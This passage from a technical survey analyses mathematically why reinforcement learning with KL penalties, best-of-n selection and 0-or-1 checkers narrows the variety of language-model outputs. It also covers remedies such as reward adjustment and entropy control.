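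The general rule follows from differentiating the entropy of G with respect to λ = 1/β:

dH/dλ = −Cov( r, ln π_ref ) − λ · Var(r)

The covariance and variance are those under G. At λ = 0, where G is still the reference model, only the covariance matters. If the reward tends to be higher for text to which the reference model already assigns high probability, the covariance is positive and tilting lowers entropy from the start. In the four-response example, the covariance is 0.05. If the reward tends to be higher for unlikely text, the covariance is negative and entropy rises at first. The variance term always lowers entropy, and its weight grows as β shrinks. When the reference model is uniform, the covariance is zero, so tilting can only lower entropy.

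When a single response is best, the entropy always approaches zero as β shrinks, but a tie for best can leave it higher than the reference model's, however small β gets. Suppose the reference model gives a wrong answer 90 percent of the time and each of two correct answers 5 percent of the time, so its entropy is 0.39. A small β removes the wrong answer and leaves the correct ones at 0.5 each, which raises the entropy to 0.69. A small β therefore usually sharpens the distribution, but isn't guaranteed to.

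### Why an entropy bonus leaves the exponential in place

A natural remedy is to reward the policy for its entropy as well, by adding η·H(π) to the objective. Over a finite set of responses, the entropy is a constant minus the KL divergence from the uniform distribution, so an entropy bonus is itself a KL penalty, with a uniform reference model. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the optimum when both terms are present:

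G(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/(β+η)) · exp( r(y)/(β+η) )

The bonus flattens the reference model's distribution and weakens the effect of the reward, but a reward difference still has an exponential effect on the odds. With β and η both at 0.001, a reward gap of 0.1 produces odds of e⁵⁰ to 1, or about 5 × 10²¹, between responses that the reference model finds equally likely. Without the bonus, the odds would be far higher, at e¹⁰⁰ to 1, but sampling from either policy would produce the same single response.

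Replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus can make the target narrower. In the four-response example, a bonus with η = 0.1 and no KL penalty gives C a probability of 0.84 and the target an entropy of 0.52, whereas a KL penalty of the same strength gives an entropy of 0.82. The reference model raises A's probability, and a uniform distribution does not. A much stronger bonus restores variety but also makes bad responses more likely. At η = 1, D has a probability of 0.13, more than twice its probability in the reference model, although its reward is zero. This problem would be far worse in a real model, which could produce many more worthless strings than good ones.

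*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues the opposite, that KL and entropy regularization prevent mode collapse. It proves that the optimal policy gives a positive probability to every action the reference policy can take, so it cannot become deterministic or drop any option. The proof is correct, but a positive probability can be extremely small. The target at β = 0.01 satisfies the theorem, yet it still makes C more than 100 million times as likely as A.

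### Selecting the best of n responses

Best-of-n selection narrows the distribution with no KL term in its objective, and without training the model at all. The software draws n responses from the reference model and returns the one with the highest reward. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the exact result when no two responses have the same reward. If F(y) is the probability that one draw scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the probability that it scores strictly lower, then

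π⁽ⁿ⁾(y) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ

The first term is the chance that no draw beats y, and the second removes the cases in which y is never drawn. In the four-response example, C is selected unless it is never drawn, so its probability is 1 − 0.85ⁿ, which is 0.48 with 4 draws and 0.93 with 16. The entropy falls from 1.14 with one draw to 0.76 with 4 and 0.26 with 16. Selecting by reward is enough to cause this concentration, so a reverse-KL penalty is not needed to explain it.

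The two methods concentrate probability differently. Best-of-n depends only on how the rewards rank, not on the gaps between them. If A's reward rose from 0.8 to 0.999, best-of-n would give the same probabilities, but the tilted distribution at β = 0.1 would make A more than three times as probable as C. Best-of-n also cannot multiply any response's probability by more than n, a limit that tilting lacks. A response that the reference model produces once in a million attempts will appear at most 16 times in a million under best-of-16, while a small enough β can make it nearly certain.

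Best-of-n usually has a slightly higher KL than a tilted distribution with the same average reward. With 4 draws, the example has an average reward of 0.894 and a KL of 0.52 from the reference model. The tilted distribution that matches this reward, at β ≈ 0.13, has a KL of 0.43 and a higher entropy, 0.94 instead of 0.76. Beirami and colleagues cite a later proof by Yang and colleagues that best-of-n approaches the optimal trade-off between reward and KL asymptotically. They also show that ln n − (n−1)/n, which many papers had used as the KL of best-of-n, is only an upper bound. For n = 4 the bound is 0.64, compared with the example's actual KL of 0.52. If the model has just two equally likely responses, the formula grows without limit as n increases, although the actual KL never exceeds ln 2.

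The divergence can be much larger in the other direction. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives n − 1 − ln n as the corresponding bound on forward KL. For 16 draws, the bounds are 1.8 for reverse KL and 12.2 for forward KL. The forward bound is larger because best-of-16 almost never returns the reference model's low-scoring responses.

### Values of β in practice, and stopping early

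Early work on RLHF adjusted β during training. According to Lambert, the first paper to apply RLHF to language models set a target KL divergence and used a controller to change β by at most 2 percent per update, raising β when the divergence was above the target and lowering it when the divergence was below. Runs with different random seeds therefore used the same KL budget. In the four-response example, a budget of 0.68 nats would lead to β = 0.1 if training converged.

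Most later recipes use a small constant β. Lambert gives 0.05 as the current setting in open-instruct, an open-source training library, and GX-Chen and colleagues take 0.001 as typical. With rewards between 0 and 1, a reward gap of 0.1 between two responses that are equally likely under the reference model gives odds of 7.4 to 1 at β = 0.05 and e^100 to 1 at β = 0.001. Even at β = 0.05, the target in the four-response example gives C 94 percent of the probability. Lambert also describes TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal. A small KL penalty made collapse less severe there but lowered the reward, and the final version sets β to zero.

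These formulas describe a policy that has finished converging, and most training runs stop well before that. In an idealized case, each training step would multiply the probability of every response y by exp(s·r(y)), where s is a small step size, and then normalize. After t steps, the policy would be the tilted distribution with β = 1/(s·t), even though the objective contained no penalty. Stopping after fewer steps would therefore have the same effect as using a larger β. With s = 0.01, for example, the four-response policy would match the β = 0.1 row of the table after 1,000 steps and the β = 0.05 row after 2,000.

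Some evidence suggests that a KL penalty and early stopping are interchangeable in practice. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping once the KL reaches a threshold. It cites a finding that, at the same KL, the penalty achieved a higher score from the reward model but no more of the true reward that the model approximates. This evidence comes from RLHF before 2024 and concerns reward, so it does not establish that the two methods preserve the same variety of responses. Ordinary gradient training also departs from the idealized steps, because the size of each update depends on how often the policy already produces a response. Two policies with the same KL and the same average reward can therefore differ in which responses they keep.

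## When all correct answers earn the same reward

When one response has a higher reward than every other, a small β makes it the only likely output. This rarely happens with the checkers used in RLVR, because they return only 1 or 0 and most problems have many correct responses. Even for a math problem with a single numerical answer, countless responses can earn a 1, since the checker usually compares only the final number.

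### A flat optimum

Under a 0-or-1 checker, the expected reward equals the total probability of the correct responses, however the policy divides that total among them. For the prime-number prompt, a policy has an average reward of 1 whether it always answers 23, answers 23 and 29 equally often, or keeps the reference model's two-to-one ratio between them.

Without a penalty, infinitely many distributions share the maximum expected reward, which Dymetman calls a degeneracy. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* proves the same result and points out that each distribution is a stationary point, so the expected gradient is zero once a policy reaches any of them. GRPO has the same property because all the correct responses in a group receive the same advantage. A 0-or-1 reward therefore creates no pressure toward a single response, but it also doesn't restore a correct answer that the policy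 has lost.

### The filtered model

A KL penalty breaks the tie. Let p₀ be the probability that the reference model answers a given problem correctly. The factor exp(r/β) takes only two values, e^(1/β) for correct responses and 1 for incorrect ones, so the tilted distribution is

G(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(1/β) / Z  if y is correct

G(y) = π_ref(y) / Z  if y is incorrect

Z = p₀ · e^(1/β) + 1 − p₀

For two correct responses, the factor e^(1/β)/Z cancels when one probability is divided by the other:

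G(y₁)/G(y₂) = π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)

The ratio between the target probabilities of two correct answers does not depend on β. If one correct answer is twice as likely as another in the reference model, it is also twice as likely in the target, whether β is 1 or 0.001. The same holds for two incorrect answers.

Splitting the KL divergence into parts shows why. If the policy is correct with probability μ, then

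KL(π‖π_ref) = KL(μ‖p₀) + μ · KL(π⁺‖π_ref⁺) + (1−μ) · KL(π⁻‖π_ref⁻)

where the plus and minus signs mark the distributions among correct and among incorrect responses. The first term is the cost of changing the success rate, and the other two are the costs of rearranging responses within each group. Rearranging them earns no reward, so the best policy leaves both groups as they were. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the ratio also survives under a forward-KL penalty, which is why 23 remained twice as likely as 29 under both penalties in the earlier example.

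As β approaches 0, the incorrect responses disappear and G approaches the filtered model:

p*(y) = π_ref(y)/p₀ if y is correct, and 0 otherwise

Anyone with a checker can sample from this distribution by drawing responses from the reference model and discarding the incorrect ones. For the prime-number prompt, it gives 23 a probability of 2/3 and 29 a probability of 1/3. Dymetman proves that it is the closest fully correct distribution to the reference model. For any distribution q that contains only correct responses,

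KL(q‖π_ref) = KL(q‖p*) + ln(1/p₀)

The last term is the same for every such q, so the total is smallest when q equals p*.

But the penalty breaks the tie only weakly. A fully correct policy q scores β · KL(q‖p*) less than the filtered model. For a policy that always answers 23, the divergence is ln 1.5 = 0.41, so at β = 0.001 it scores only 0.0004 less. Raising accuracy by 0.04 percentage points would raise the score by the same amount.

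An example from Dymetman shows how this affects policies that fall short of the filtered model. Three of five possible responses are correct, and the filtered model gives them probabilities of 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. One policy keeps these proportions but is wrong 7 percent of the time. A second is wrong only 2 percent of the time but gives the third answer a probability of 0.88. The second policy scores higher than the first when β is below about 0.064. The filtered model would score higher than both at a small enough β, so the second policy is a danger only if training cannot reach the filtered model.

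### How β sets the share of correct answers

Adding up the probabilities of the correct responses in G gives the target's success rate μ. Dymetman solves this for β and also derives the KL cost:

μ = p₀ · e^(1/β) / (1 − p₀ + p₀ · e^(1/β))

1/β = ln(μ/(1−μ)) + ln((1−p₀)/p₀)

KL(G‖π_ref) = μ ln(μ/p₀) + (1−μ) ln((1−μ)/(1−p₀))

Given p₀, any one of β, μ and the KL divergence determines the other two. The earlier β values of 0.23 and 0.45, for a target that is correct 90 percent of the time, come from the second formula. The table adds the KL divergences in nats, a weaker reference model and a stricter target.

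| Reference model's success rate | β for 90% correct | KL cost | β for 99% correct | KL cost | KL cost of the filtered model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.147 | 3.82 | 0.109 | 4.50 | 4.61 |
| 10% | 0.228 | 1.76 | 0.147 | 2.22 | 2.30 |
| 50% | 0.455 | 0.37 | 0.218 | 0.64 | 0.69 |

The target's KL divergence from the reference model never exceeds ln(1/p₀), the divergence of the filtered model, however small β becomes. The values of β used in practice are also far below those in the table. At β = 0.05, only about one in five million responses from the target would be wrong, even on a problem that the reference model solves 1 percent of the time. The target is then practically identical to the filtered model, and lowering β to 0.001 makes no difference detectable by sampling, unlike with graded rewards.

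### Variety kept, or bias kept

Kruszewski and colleagues regard the filtered model as a good target because it removes errors and preserves the range of valid responses. GX-Chen and colleagues see it as a defect that correct answers keep the same relative probabilities as in the reference model, and their project page lists this as one of two reasons for mode collapse. If the reference model gives one correct answer a much higher probability than another, so does the optimum, and changing β does not alter the ratio between them.

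Suppose a reference model solves a problem 10 percent of the time, almost always by the same method. The common method accounts for 9.9 percent of all its responses and a rare one for 0.1 percent. In the filtered model these become 99 percent and 1 percent. The rare method is now ten times as likely as before, and the chance of seeing it at least once in 16 samples rises from 1.6 to 15 percent, but the common method is still 99 times as likely. Kruszewski and colleagues judge the filtered model against the reference model, and by that standard it has lost nothing. GX-Chen and colleagues use the same mathematics but call a distribution multimodal only if every high-reward response has a high probability, so under their definition the filtered model has already collapsed.

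The relative probabilities of correct responses stay the same, but a method's overall share of responses can still fall. For example, a reference model might use two methods equally often, with one succeeding half the time and the other a tenth of the time. Once the incorrect responses are filtered out, the model uses the two methods in a ratio of five to one. A measure that counted methods across all responses would show less variety, even though training only removed errors.

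If a checker accepts some wrong answers, the optimum also preserves their share of the probability on accepted answers. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a small network on 64 single-digit multiplication problems with a checker that accepted the right answer and one particular wrong answer to each problem. There were only 100 possible answers, so they could calculate every probability exactly. Before reward training, the wrong answer held an average of 12.8 percent of the probability on accepted answers. At the optimum this share would be the same for every β, because the checker gives both answers the same reward. They also prove that the idealized update, which multiplies each probability by a factor that depends only on its reward, preserves the ratio between the two answers' probabilities at every step, so stopping such training early would not change the share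 either.

*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* proposes a different target that gives every correct answer the same probability. One argument for it is robustness, since an even split keeps the most correct probability in the worst case. If the common method in the 99-to-1 example stopped working, the filtered model would keep 1 percent of its correct probability, while an even split would keep half.

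A second argument for the even split is that it is the limit of the policies that maximize reward plus an entropy bonus, η·H(π), as η approaches zero. For any positive η, the optimum makes each correct response e^(1/η) times as likely as each incorrect one, so the correct responses are equally likely but the incorrect ones keep some probability. With 100-token responses and a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about e^1082 possible strings, and η would have to be below about 0.0009 for one correct string to be more likely than all the incorrect ones combined. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* avoids this problem by penalizing unevenness only among correct responses. In tests of three models on five mathematics benchmarks, its largest improvement over GRPO in pass@64 on AIME24, a set of competition problems, was 10 percentage points.

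However, an even split over correct strings is not always desirable. A correct solution remains correct if the model adds an irrelevant sentence, and there are far more padded solutions than concise ones, so a policy that gave them all equal probability would nearly always produce a padded one. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* avoids this problem in its analysis of training by treating all solutions that share a strategy as one answer.

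### Raising the reward of rare correct answers

GX-Chen and colleagues change the target distribution by adjusting the rewards. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), starts from the log-odds formula for the tilted distribution. By this formula, two responses have equal probability when the rarer one's reward is higher by β times the difference in their log-probabilities under the reference model.

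In each batch, MARA takes all the responses whose reward reaches a chosen threshold and picks the one with the highest probability under the reference model as the anchor, z. It then replaces the reward of every response y above the threshold with

r̄(y) = r(z) + β · ( ln π_ref(z) − ln π_ref(y) )

and leaves the other rewards alone. Substituting the new reward into the tilted distribution gives

π_ref(y) · exp(r̄(y)/β) = π_ref(z) · exp(r(z)/β)

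The right-hand side is the same for every y above the threshold, so all the good responses are equally likely at the optimum. In the prime-number example with β = 0.1, 23 is the anchor and its reward stays at 1, while the reward for 29 rises to 1 + 0.1 × ln 2 = 1.069. The target probability is then almost exactly 0.5 for each prime and about 0.00001 for 27.

Combining the adjusted reward with the KL penalty shows how MARA affects training. For a good response, the reward minus the penalty is

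r̄(y) − β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) = constant − β ln π(y)

The reference model's probability for y no longer appears, leaving an entropy bonus that applies only to good responses. MARA keeps the ordinary penalty for bad responses and doesn't require a separate measure of how different two responses are.

The adjustment is proportional to β, so MARA has no effect in recipes that set β to zero. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) proposes a bonus that also works when β is zero. It ranks the responses in a group by probability and reduces the reward of correct ones by up to about a quarter, with the largest reduction for the most probable.

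Long responses may cause a different problem for MARA. The reference log-probabilities of two correct solutions could plausibly differ by 100 nats when the texts are several hundred tokens long. At β = 0.05, the bonus would then be 5, or five times the reward for being correct. This would strongly reinforce unusual wording that happened to accompany a correct answer.

### Writing 1 or 2

GX-Chen and colleagues tested MARA on a task with two correct answers. They asked Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, to generate 1 or 2 with equal probability and put the number between specified tags. The reward was 1 for a correctly formatted 1 or 2 and 0 for anything else. They repeated the training with a range of β values and random seeds.

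In most runs, the model learned the format and reached an average reward close to 1. All but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty converged on a single answer, usually the number 1, which the original model already favored. Many of the MARA runs produced both numbers about equally often, with no loss of accuracy. MARA also gave more variety at the same accuracy when GX-Chen and colleagues replaced the reverse-KL penalty with a forward one.

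This is good evidence that adjusting the rewards can keep a model producing two short answers instead of just one. However, the prompt also asked for an even split, and the reward in this task did not depend on how often the model chose each number.

The drug-design experiments are a more realistic test, although their rewards are graded. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a model that writes molecules as text, using a reward that combined predicted binding to a target protein, drug-likeness and ease of synthesis. They added MARA to REINVENT, an established reinforcement learning method for molecule design, and allowed each run 10,000 reward evaluations. On two tasks with two reward thresholds each, MARA found 4 to 12 percent more distinct high-reward molecules, but only two of the four gains were statistically significant across five seeds. On one task, REINVENT alone scored significantly higher,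 67 against 59, on a measure of how many structurally different groups the molecules covered. MARA therefore seems to help a little in finding more good molecules, but not more kinds of them. Its effect in open-ended chat also depends on how variety is measured.

### A collapse that goes further than the optimum

GX-Chen and colleagues describe diversity collapse as a natural consequence of solving the reinforcement learning problem correctly. This explains the collapse in the 1-or-2 task only if the original model almost never wrote 2. They report that the model favored 1 but don't give a ratio. If it wrote 1 three times as often as 2, the optimum would still produce a 2 in a quarter of its valid answers, at every β. And if most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, the others must have settled on 2, the original model's less likely answer, which is not the optimum at any β.

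The fall in pass@k is just as hard to explain this way. The formula for μ implies that the target has a higher success rate than the reference model on every problem the reference model solves sometimes but not always, so pass@k should rise at every k. Without a penalty, the optimum would solve all of these problems every time. Yet Yue and colleagues found more problems with a success rate of exactly 0 after training. They tested on problems not used in training, so imperfect generalization may account for part of the loss.

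Li, Pandey and Chen found that training changed the ratio between equally rewarded answers in their multiplication network. When the checker accepted each wrong answer on only one problem, ordinary gradient training cut wrong answers' share of the probability on accepted answers from about 12.8 to 2.5 percent, although the checker rewarded them exactly as much as the right ones. This improved the model, but the optimum would have preserved the ratio. *Rewarding the Unlikely* reports a similar discrepancy for GRPO, which rarely reinforced uncommon correct solutions in practice even though its objective does not favor common ones. A likely cause is that an ordinary gradient step, unlike the idealized one, can change the ratio between two equally rewarded answers.

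## Why training narrows the model further than the optimum requires

With a 0-or-1 reward, the optimum keeps every correct answer that the reference model can give, in the original proportions. Trained models often lose some of these answers. This may be partly because the model cannot represent its target exactly. Even when it can, ordinary gradient updates favor answers that are already common, and the model learns only from the answers sampled during training.

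### Targets that a model cannot represent

A model that writes one token at a time can easily learn to produce a single correct string, because it only has to give a high probability to the next token of that string at each step. Dymetman describes this as memorizing one path. Matching the filtered model (the reference model with its incorrect responses removed) is much harder. If s(prefix) is the probability that the reference model finishes correctly from a given beginning, the filtered model chooses its next token t with probability

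p*(t | prefix) = π_ref(t | prefix) · s(prefix + t) / s(prefix)

To match the filtered model, the policy has to capture how each possible token changes the reference model's chance of eventually succeeding. In a long proof, that can mean judging an approach from its first line. Dymetman cites work by Lin and colleagues showing that, for some reference models and simple checkers, limited computation prevents any standard autoregressive model from matching the filtered model.

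When the target is out of reach, the objective has to choose among imperfect policies. For two policies π and π′ with success rates μ and μ′, the difference in score is

J(π′) − J(π) = (μ′ − μ) − β · ( KL(π′‖π_ref) − KL(π‖π_ref) )

At β = 0.001, a gain of one percentage point in accuracy offsets 10 nats of divergence. A small β therefore favors the most accurate policy the model can represent, which Dymetman expects to be one that has memorized a few strings. The identity is exact, but the claim about which policies are most accurate is an informal judgment about language models. Dymetman calls the conclusion a qualitative prediction, not a formal guarantee.

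Dymetman illustrates this with a model small enough to calculate exactly. A response has three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, which gives 27 possible sequences. The checker accepts the nine sequences whose first and last tokens match, and the reference model is correct about 35 percent of the time. The policy is a bigram model, which chooses each token based only on the previous one, so it cannot make the last token depend directly on the first. Dymetman used exact gradients to maximize the reward with a reverse-KL penalty at several values of β.

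| β | Entropy of the trained policy | Most probable sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 (37%), the rest spread over about 18 others |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 (97%), 020 (1.7%), 010 (0.5%) |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 000 (99.3%) |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

The policy's entropy is about 3.1 at the largest β, compared with about 2.0 for the filtered model. At β = 0.1, the policy puts 97 percent of its probability on one sequence, and its entropy is far below the filtered model's. A bigram model can cover the filtered model's range far better, but the bigram model with the best fit by forward KL is correct only 39 percent of the time.

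Misspecification accounts for only part of this collapse. A bigram policy can be fully correct only if each middle token always leads to the same last token, so it can use at most three of the nine correct sequences. This explains the loss of six sequences but not of the other two. A policy that picks a first token and repeats it twice can produce 000, 111 and 222 in the reference model's proportions. It is always correct and has a lower KL from the reference model than a policy that always answers 000, so it scores higher at every β, but gradient ascent did not find it.

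Dymetman repeated the experiment with eight random reference models. At β = 0.02, the average entropy was 0.23 with a standard deviation of 0.27, so some runs probably kept more than one sequence. He also let the last token depend on both earlier ones, which allowed the policy to represent the filtered model exactly. The policy still collapsed when it was trained from the reference model with a small β. Starting from a policy already trained at a moderate β reduced the collapse substantially. Dymetman calls this an optimization gap, meaning that the policy can represent the optimum but training does not reach it. He reports the result in a remark without figures, but a smaller example shows how such a gap can arise.

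### How gradient steps favor the leading answer

Suppose a prompt has two correct answers and one wrong answer, each with its own logit z. The probability p₁ is then e^(z₁) divided by the sum of all three exponentials (the softmax function). The expected reward is V = p₁ + p₂, the share of correct answers. Its derivatives with respect to the three logits are

∂V/∂z₁ = p₁(1 − V)

∂V/∂z₂ = p₂(1 − V)

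∂V/∂z₃ = −V(1 − V)

Gradient ascent changes each logit at a rate proportional to its derivative. Since ln(p₁/p₂) = z₁ − z₂, the log ratio of the two correct answers changes at the rate

d/dt ln(p₁/p₂) = (p₁ − p₂)(1 − V)

This is positive whenever the first answer is more common and the policy still makes mistakes. Both answers have the same advantage, 1 − V, over the average reward, but the policy samples the more common one more often and so reinforces it more often. The lead therefore grows faster as it gets larger, until mistakes become rare and 1 − V is too small to sustain the growth.

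By contrast, the idealized update, which multiplies each probability by exp(ηr), keeps the ratio between the two correct answers' probabilities fixed. The table compares the two updates when the correct answers start at 0.3 and 0.1 and the wrong one starts at 0.6.

| Share correct | Ratio under gradient ascent | Rarer answer's probability | Ratio under idealized update | Rarer answer's probability |
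|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3 to 1 | 0.100 | 3 to 1 | 0.100 |
| 70% | 4.6 to 1 | 0.125 | 3 to 1 | 0.175 |
| 90% | 8 to 1 | 0.100 | 3 to 1 | 0.225 |
| 99% | 24 to 1 | 0.040 | 3 to 1 | 0.248 |
| 99.9% | 74 to 1 | 0.013 | 3 to 1 | 0.250 |

(The gradient column has an exact solution, because e^(−z₁) − e^(−z₂) and the sum of the three logits both stay constant along the path.)

The rarer answer at first gains probability from the wrong answer. Once about 70 percent of responses are correct, it starts to lose probability, even though the checker still rewards it every time. Much of the narrowing comes late, with the ratio tripling as accuracy rises from 90 to 99 percent. This is consistent with Chen and colleagues' finding that common answers extend their lead after accuracy has levelled off. GRPO also divides the advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With large groups,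 this changes how fast the policy moves along the path but not the path itself.

A small KL penalty does little to stop the drift. At 99 percent accuracy and β = 0.001, the push away from a ratio of 3 to 1 is about 44 times as strong as the penalty's pull back toward it. The penalty would eventually bring the ratio back, since the optimum still has a ratio of 3 to 1, but only after mistakes had become extremely rare.

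The example also reproduces the benefit of a warm start. The optimum at β = 0.38 is correct 90 percent of the time and keeps the original 3 to 1 ratio between the two correct answers, with probabilities of 0.675, 0.225 and 0.1. Gradient ascent from there with no penalty reaches 99 percent accuracy at a ratio of about 7 to 1, compared with 24 to 1 from the original starting point. The ratio grows less because there are fewer mistakes left to correct, which gives the more likely correct answer less time to extend its lead.

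The derivation is a proof only for a model that has a separate logit for each answer and is trained with very small steps along the exact gradient. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) also assumes independent logits in its analysis, but acknowledges that a real model's logits come from entangled parameters. In a real model, training on one prompt changes the answers to others, which can speed up the drift or reverse it.

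*Rewarding the Unlikely* looked for the effect in a full-sized system. He, Fried and Welleck trained DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a model that writes proofs in the formal language Lean, with GRPO for one pass through 9,600 theorems, drawing 32 proofs per theorem. For the first 800 theorems, they ranked the correct proofs by their probability before training and checked which had become more probable by the end. Proofs that started out more probable were more likely to increase in probability, and the rarest correct proofs almost never did. The trained model did better than the original with up to 16 attempts per theorem, but worse with several hundred.

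This result is puzzling given GRPO's loss alone. GRPO limits the relative change in a response's probability at each update, and the limit is the same for rare and common responses. Raising a rare proof's probability by 20 percent takes less probability mass than raising a common one's by 20 percent, and it earns the same credit. He and colleagues therefore suspect a bias in the optimizer. The softmax example suggests that the effect doesn't require an unusual optimizer, because plain gradient ascent can also lower the probability of a rare answer that the checker rewards. But the measurement by He and colleagues doesn't establish that this mechanism caused the effect in the prover.

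He and colleagues found that the number of gradient steps per batch matters. With several steps, the common proofs reach GRPO's limit early and stop contributing, so the later steps act on the rare ones. The standard recipe solved 7,860 of the theorems during training, while a version with two passes over each batch solved 8,008. The original model, sampled without any training, solved 7,707. The two-pass version also had a KL penalty five times as strong, so the extra steps may not account for the whole gain, although He and colleagues report that the stronger penalty alone did not much improve success over many attempts.

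### Entropy and covariance

The best-known account of narrowing during RLVR follows the entropy of the next token. For any small change in the logits at one position in the text, the change in entropy is approximately

ΔH ≈ −Cov( ln π, Δz )

where the covariance is over tokens drawn from the policy. If the logits rise mostly for tokens that are already probable, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. The earlier formula for the entropy of the tilted distribution is a special case, in which each logit changes in proportion to the reward.

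Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, relate Δz to the advantage, the amount by which a token's reward exceeds the average. They found that the covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training and that entropy dropped sharply early on. They fitted an empirical relation between performance R and entropy H, R = −a·e^H + b, where a and b are constants. Under this relation, performance rises as entropy falls, reaching its ceiling of b − a when entropy is zero. The relation is not proven, and it may not hold for recipes that manage entropy differently.

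Rewarding a token can raise or lower entropy, depending on the token's current probability. *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) shows that raising only one token's logit lowers entropy if the token's probability is above e^(−H), where H is the current entropy, and raises entropy if it is below. This threshold is 1 divided by the effective number of choices.

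In the three-answer example, the threshold starts at 0.41. Both correct answers start below it, and entropy rises from 0.90 to about 0.98 before falling to 0.64 at 90 percent accuracy and 0.22 at 99 percent. Under the idealized update, entropy falls only to 0.61 at 99 percent accuracy, and the ratio between the correct answers stays at 3 to 1. A positive covariance therefore doesn't show whether training is removing mistakes or losing correct answers, because the covariance describes how entropy changes under any update, including one that leads straight to the optimum.

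Researchers disagree about how well the covariance predicts entropy in practice. Cui and colleagues report that the two matched exactly in their experiments, but *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found generally small rank correlations between them. That paper suggests the derivation is at fault, because the derivation calculates the logit changes for plain stochastic gradient descent, while practical training uses a different optimizer. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared 44 pairs of successive checkpoints from 11 runs. The covariance predicted the direction of the entropy change in 42 of them, with a rank correlation of 0.986 and a median error of 13 percent in the size of the change.

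The first-order formula is valid when Δz is the actual change in the logits. Predicting that change from the advantages is less certain, and this is most likely where the conflicting results disagree.

Limiting updates on the tokens with the highest covariance preserves entropy. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a summary of work by Cui and colleagues in a training library's documentation, describes a method that applies a KL penalty only to these tokens. Once entropy had levelled off under ordinary GRPO, it was more than 10 times higher under this method. Average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 45.8 to 52.2 percent for a 32-billion-parameter model, and from 38.6 to 40.6 percent for a 7-billion-parameter one. These gains suggest that the lost entropy had been useful for learning, but average accuracy does not measure how many correct ways of solving a problem the model kept.

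### Chance, and answers that are never drawn

The softmax derivation uses the exact gradient, which averages over every possible answer. Real training estimates that gradient from a few samples, and the random error in the estimate can narrow a policy even when the exact gradient is zero.

Suppose a policy gives two correct answers a probability of 0.5 each. A plain policy-gradient method that gives each answer a reward of 1, without subtracting the average reward, reinforces whichever answer it draws. With a step size of 0.5, one draw moves the split to 62–38. The updates cancel on average because each answer is equally likely to be drawn, but the policy still tends to move away from an even split. It is then more likely to draw the leading answer again.

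Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this result for planning tasks in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*. A plan is a path through a network of points, and the model chooses the next point at each step. They assume that the choice depends only on the current point and the destination, and that the policy has already eliminated every wrong step. Under those conditions, the expected forward KL from an even split over the valid steps never decreases. The proof covers plain policy gradient with a reward of 1 for a valid path and 0 otherwise. GRPO stops updating at perfect accuracy, so this particular drift can affect it only while some responses are still wrong.

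A test of the prediction used a one-layer transformer on a random network of 100 points. Without a KL penalty, the model reached 100 percent accuracy on its training pairs and stayed there. But the number of different correct paths in 100 samples kept falling until the model produced only one path for each pair. Accuracy on new pairs also declined as the paths became less varied.

A KL penalty kept more paths but limited training accuracy. Wang, Shen and colleagues also prove that with the penalty, each possible step in a stable policy either has zero probability or has a probability given by an exponential tilt of the base model. A step with zero probability can therefore stay at zero despite the penalty, although a softmax with finite logits never reaches exactly zero.

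Chance also helps explain the experiment in which GX-Chen and colleagues trained a model to write 1 or 2. Random sampling early in training can put the less common answer ahead, and the gradient then increases its lead. Some runs could therefore settle on 2 even though the original model preferred 1.

Training may never sample a rare answer. If a model makes one pass through its training problems with 32 samples each, as the theorem prover did, a correct solution with a probability of 0.5 percent has an 85 percent chance of never appearing. The policy gradient is still correct on average, because the rare solutions that do appear get large relative increases in probability. But in a single run, most solutions this rare never appear, so they receive no direct reinforcement. Their probability then depends on what training does to other responses.

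Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Policy Optimization*, call the resulting cycle "recursive space contraction". Their account starts from the standard update after drawing token y with advantage A:

Δz_k = ηA(1 − π_k) if k is the token drawn

Δz_k = −ηA·π_k for every other token

Rewarding one token lowers the logits of all the others, including valid ones. Penalizing a wrong token raises the logits of the others in proportion to their current probabilities, so most of the increase goes to tokens that were already common. As a valid alternative becomes rarer, the policy samples it less often, and training has fewer chances to reinforce it. Wang, Li and colleagues argue that the alternative has effectively disappeared from training once its expected number of samples in a batch falls below one.

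Penalties for mistakes contribute to the drift in the three-answer example. If the advantage is the reward minus the average reward V, correct draws contribute (p₁ − p₂)(1 − V)² to the growth of the log ratio, and wrong draws contribute (p₁ − p₂)(1 − V)V. These add up to the rate derived above, and at 90 percent accuracy, nine-tenths of the growth comes from penalizing mistakes.

*Anchored Policy Optimization* formally claims that rewarding one token always lowers the probability of every other token, but its proof shows only that their logits fall. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, rewarding the second with ηA = 0.1 raises the third from 0.050 to 0.054, because the dominant token's logit falls the most. The claim does hold when the rewarded token is the most probable one, which is the usual situation once a policy has started to narrow. The paper is correct that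 recovery becomes very weak for a rare token, but this does not make the loss permanent, since the token keeps some probability and training on other prompts can still affect it.

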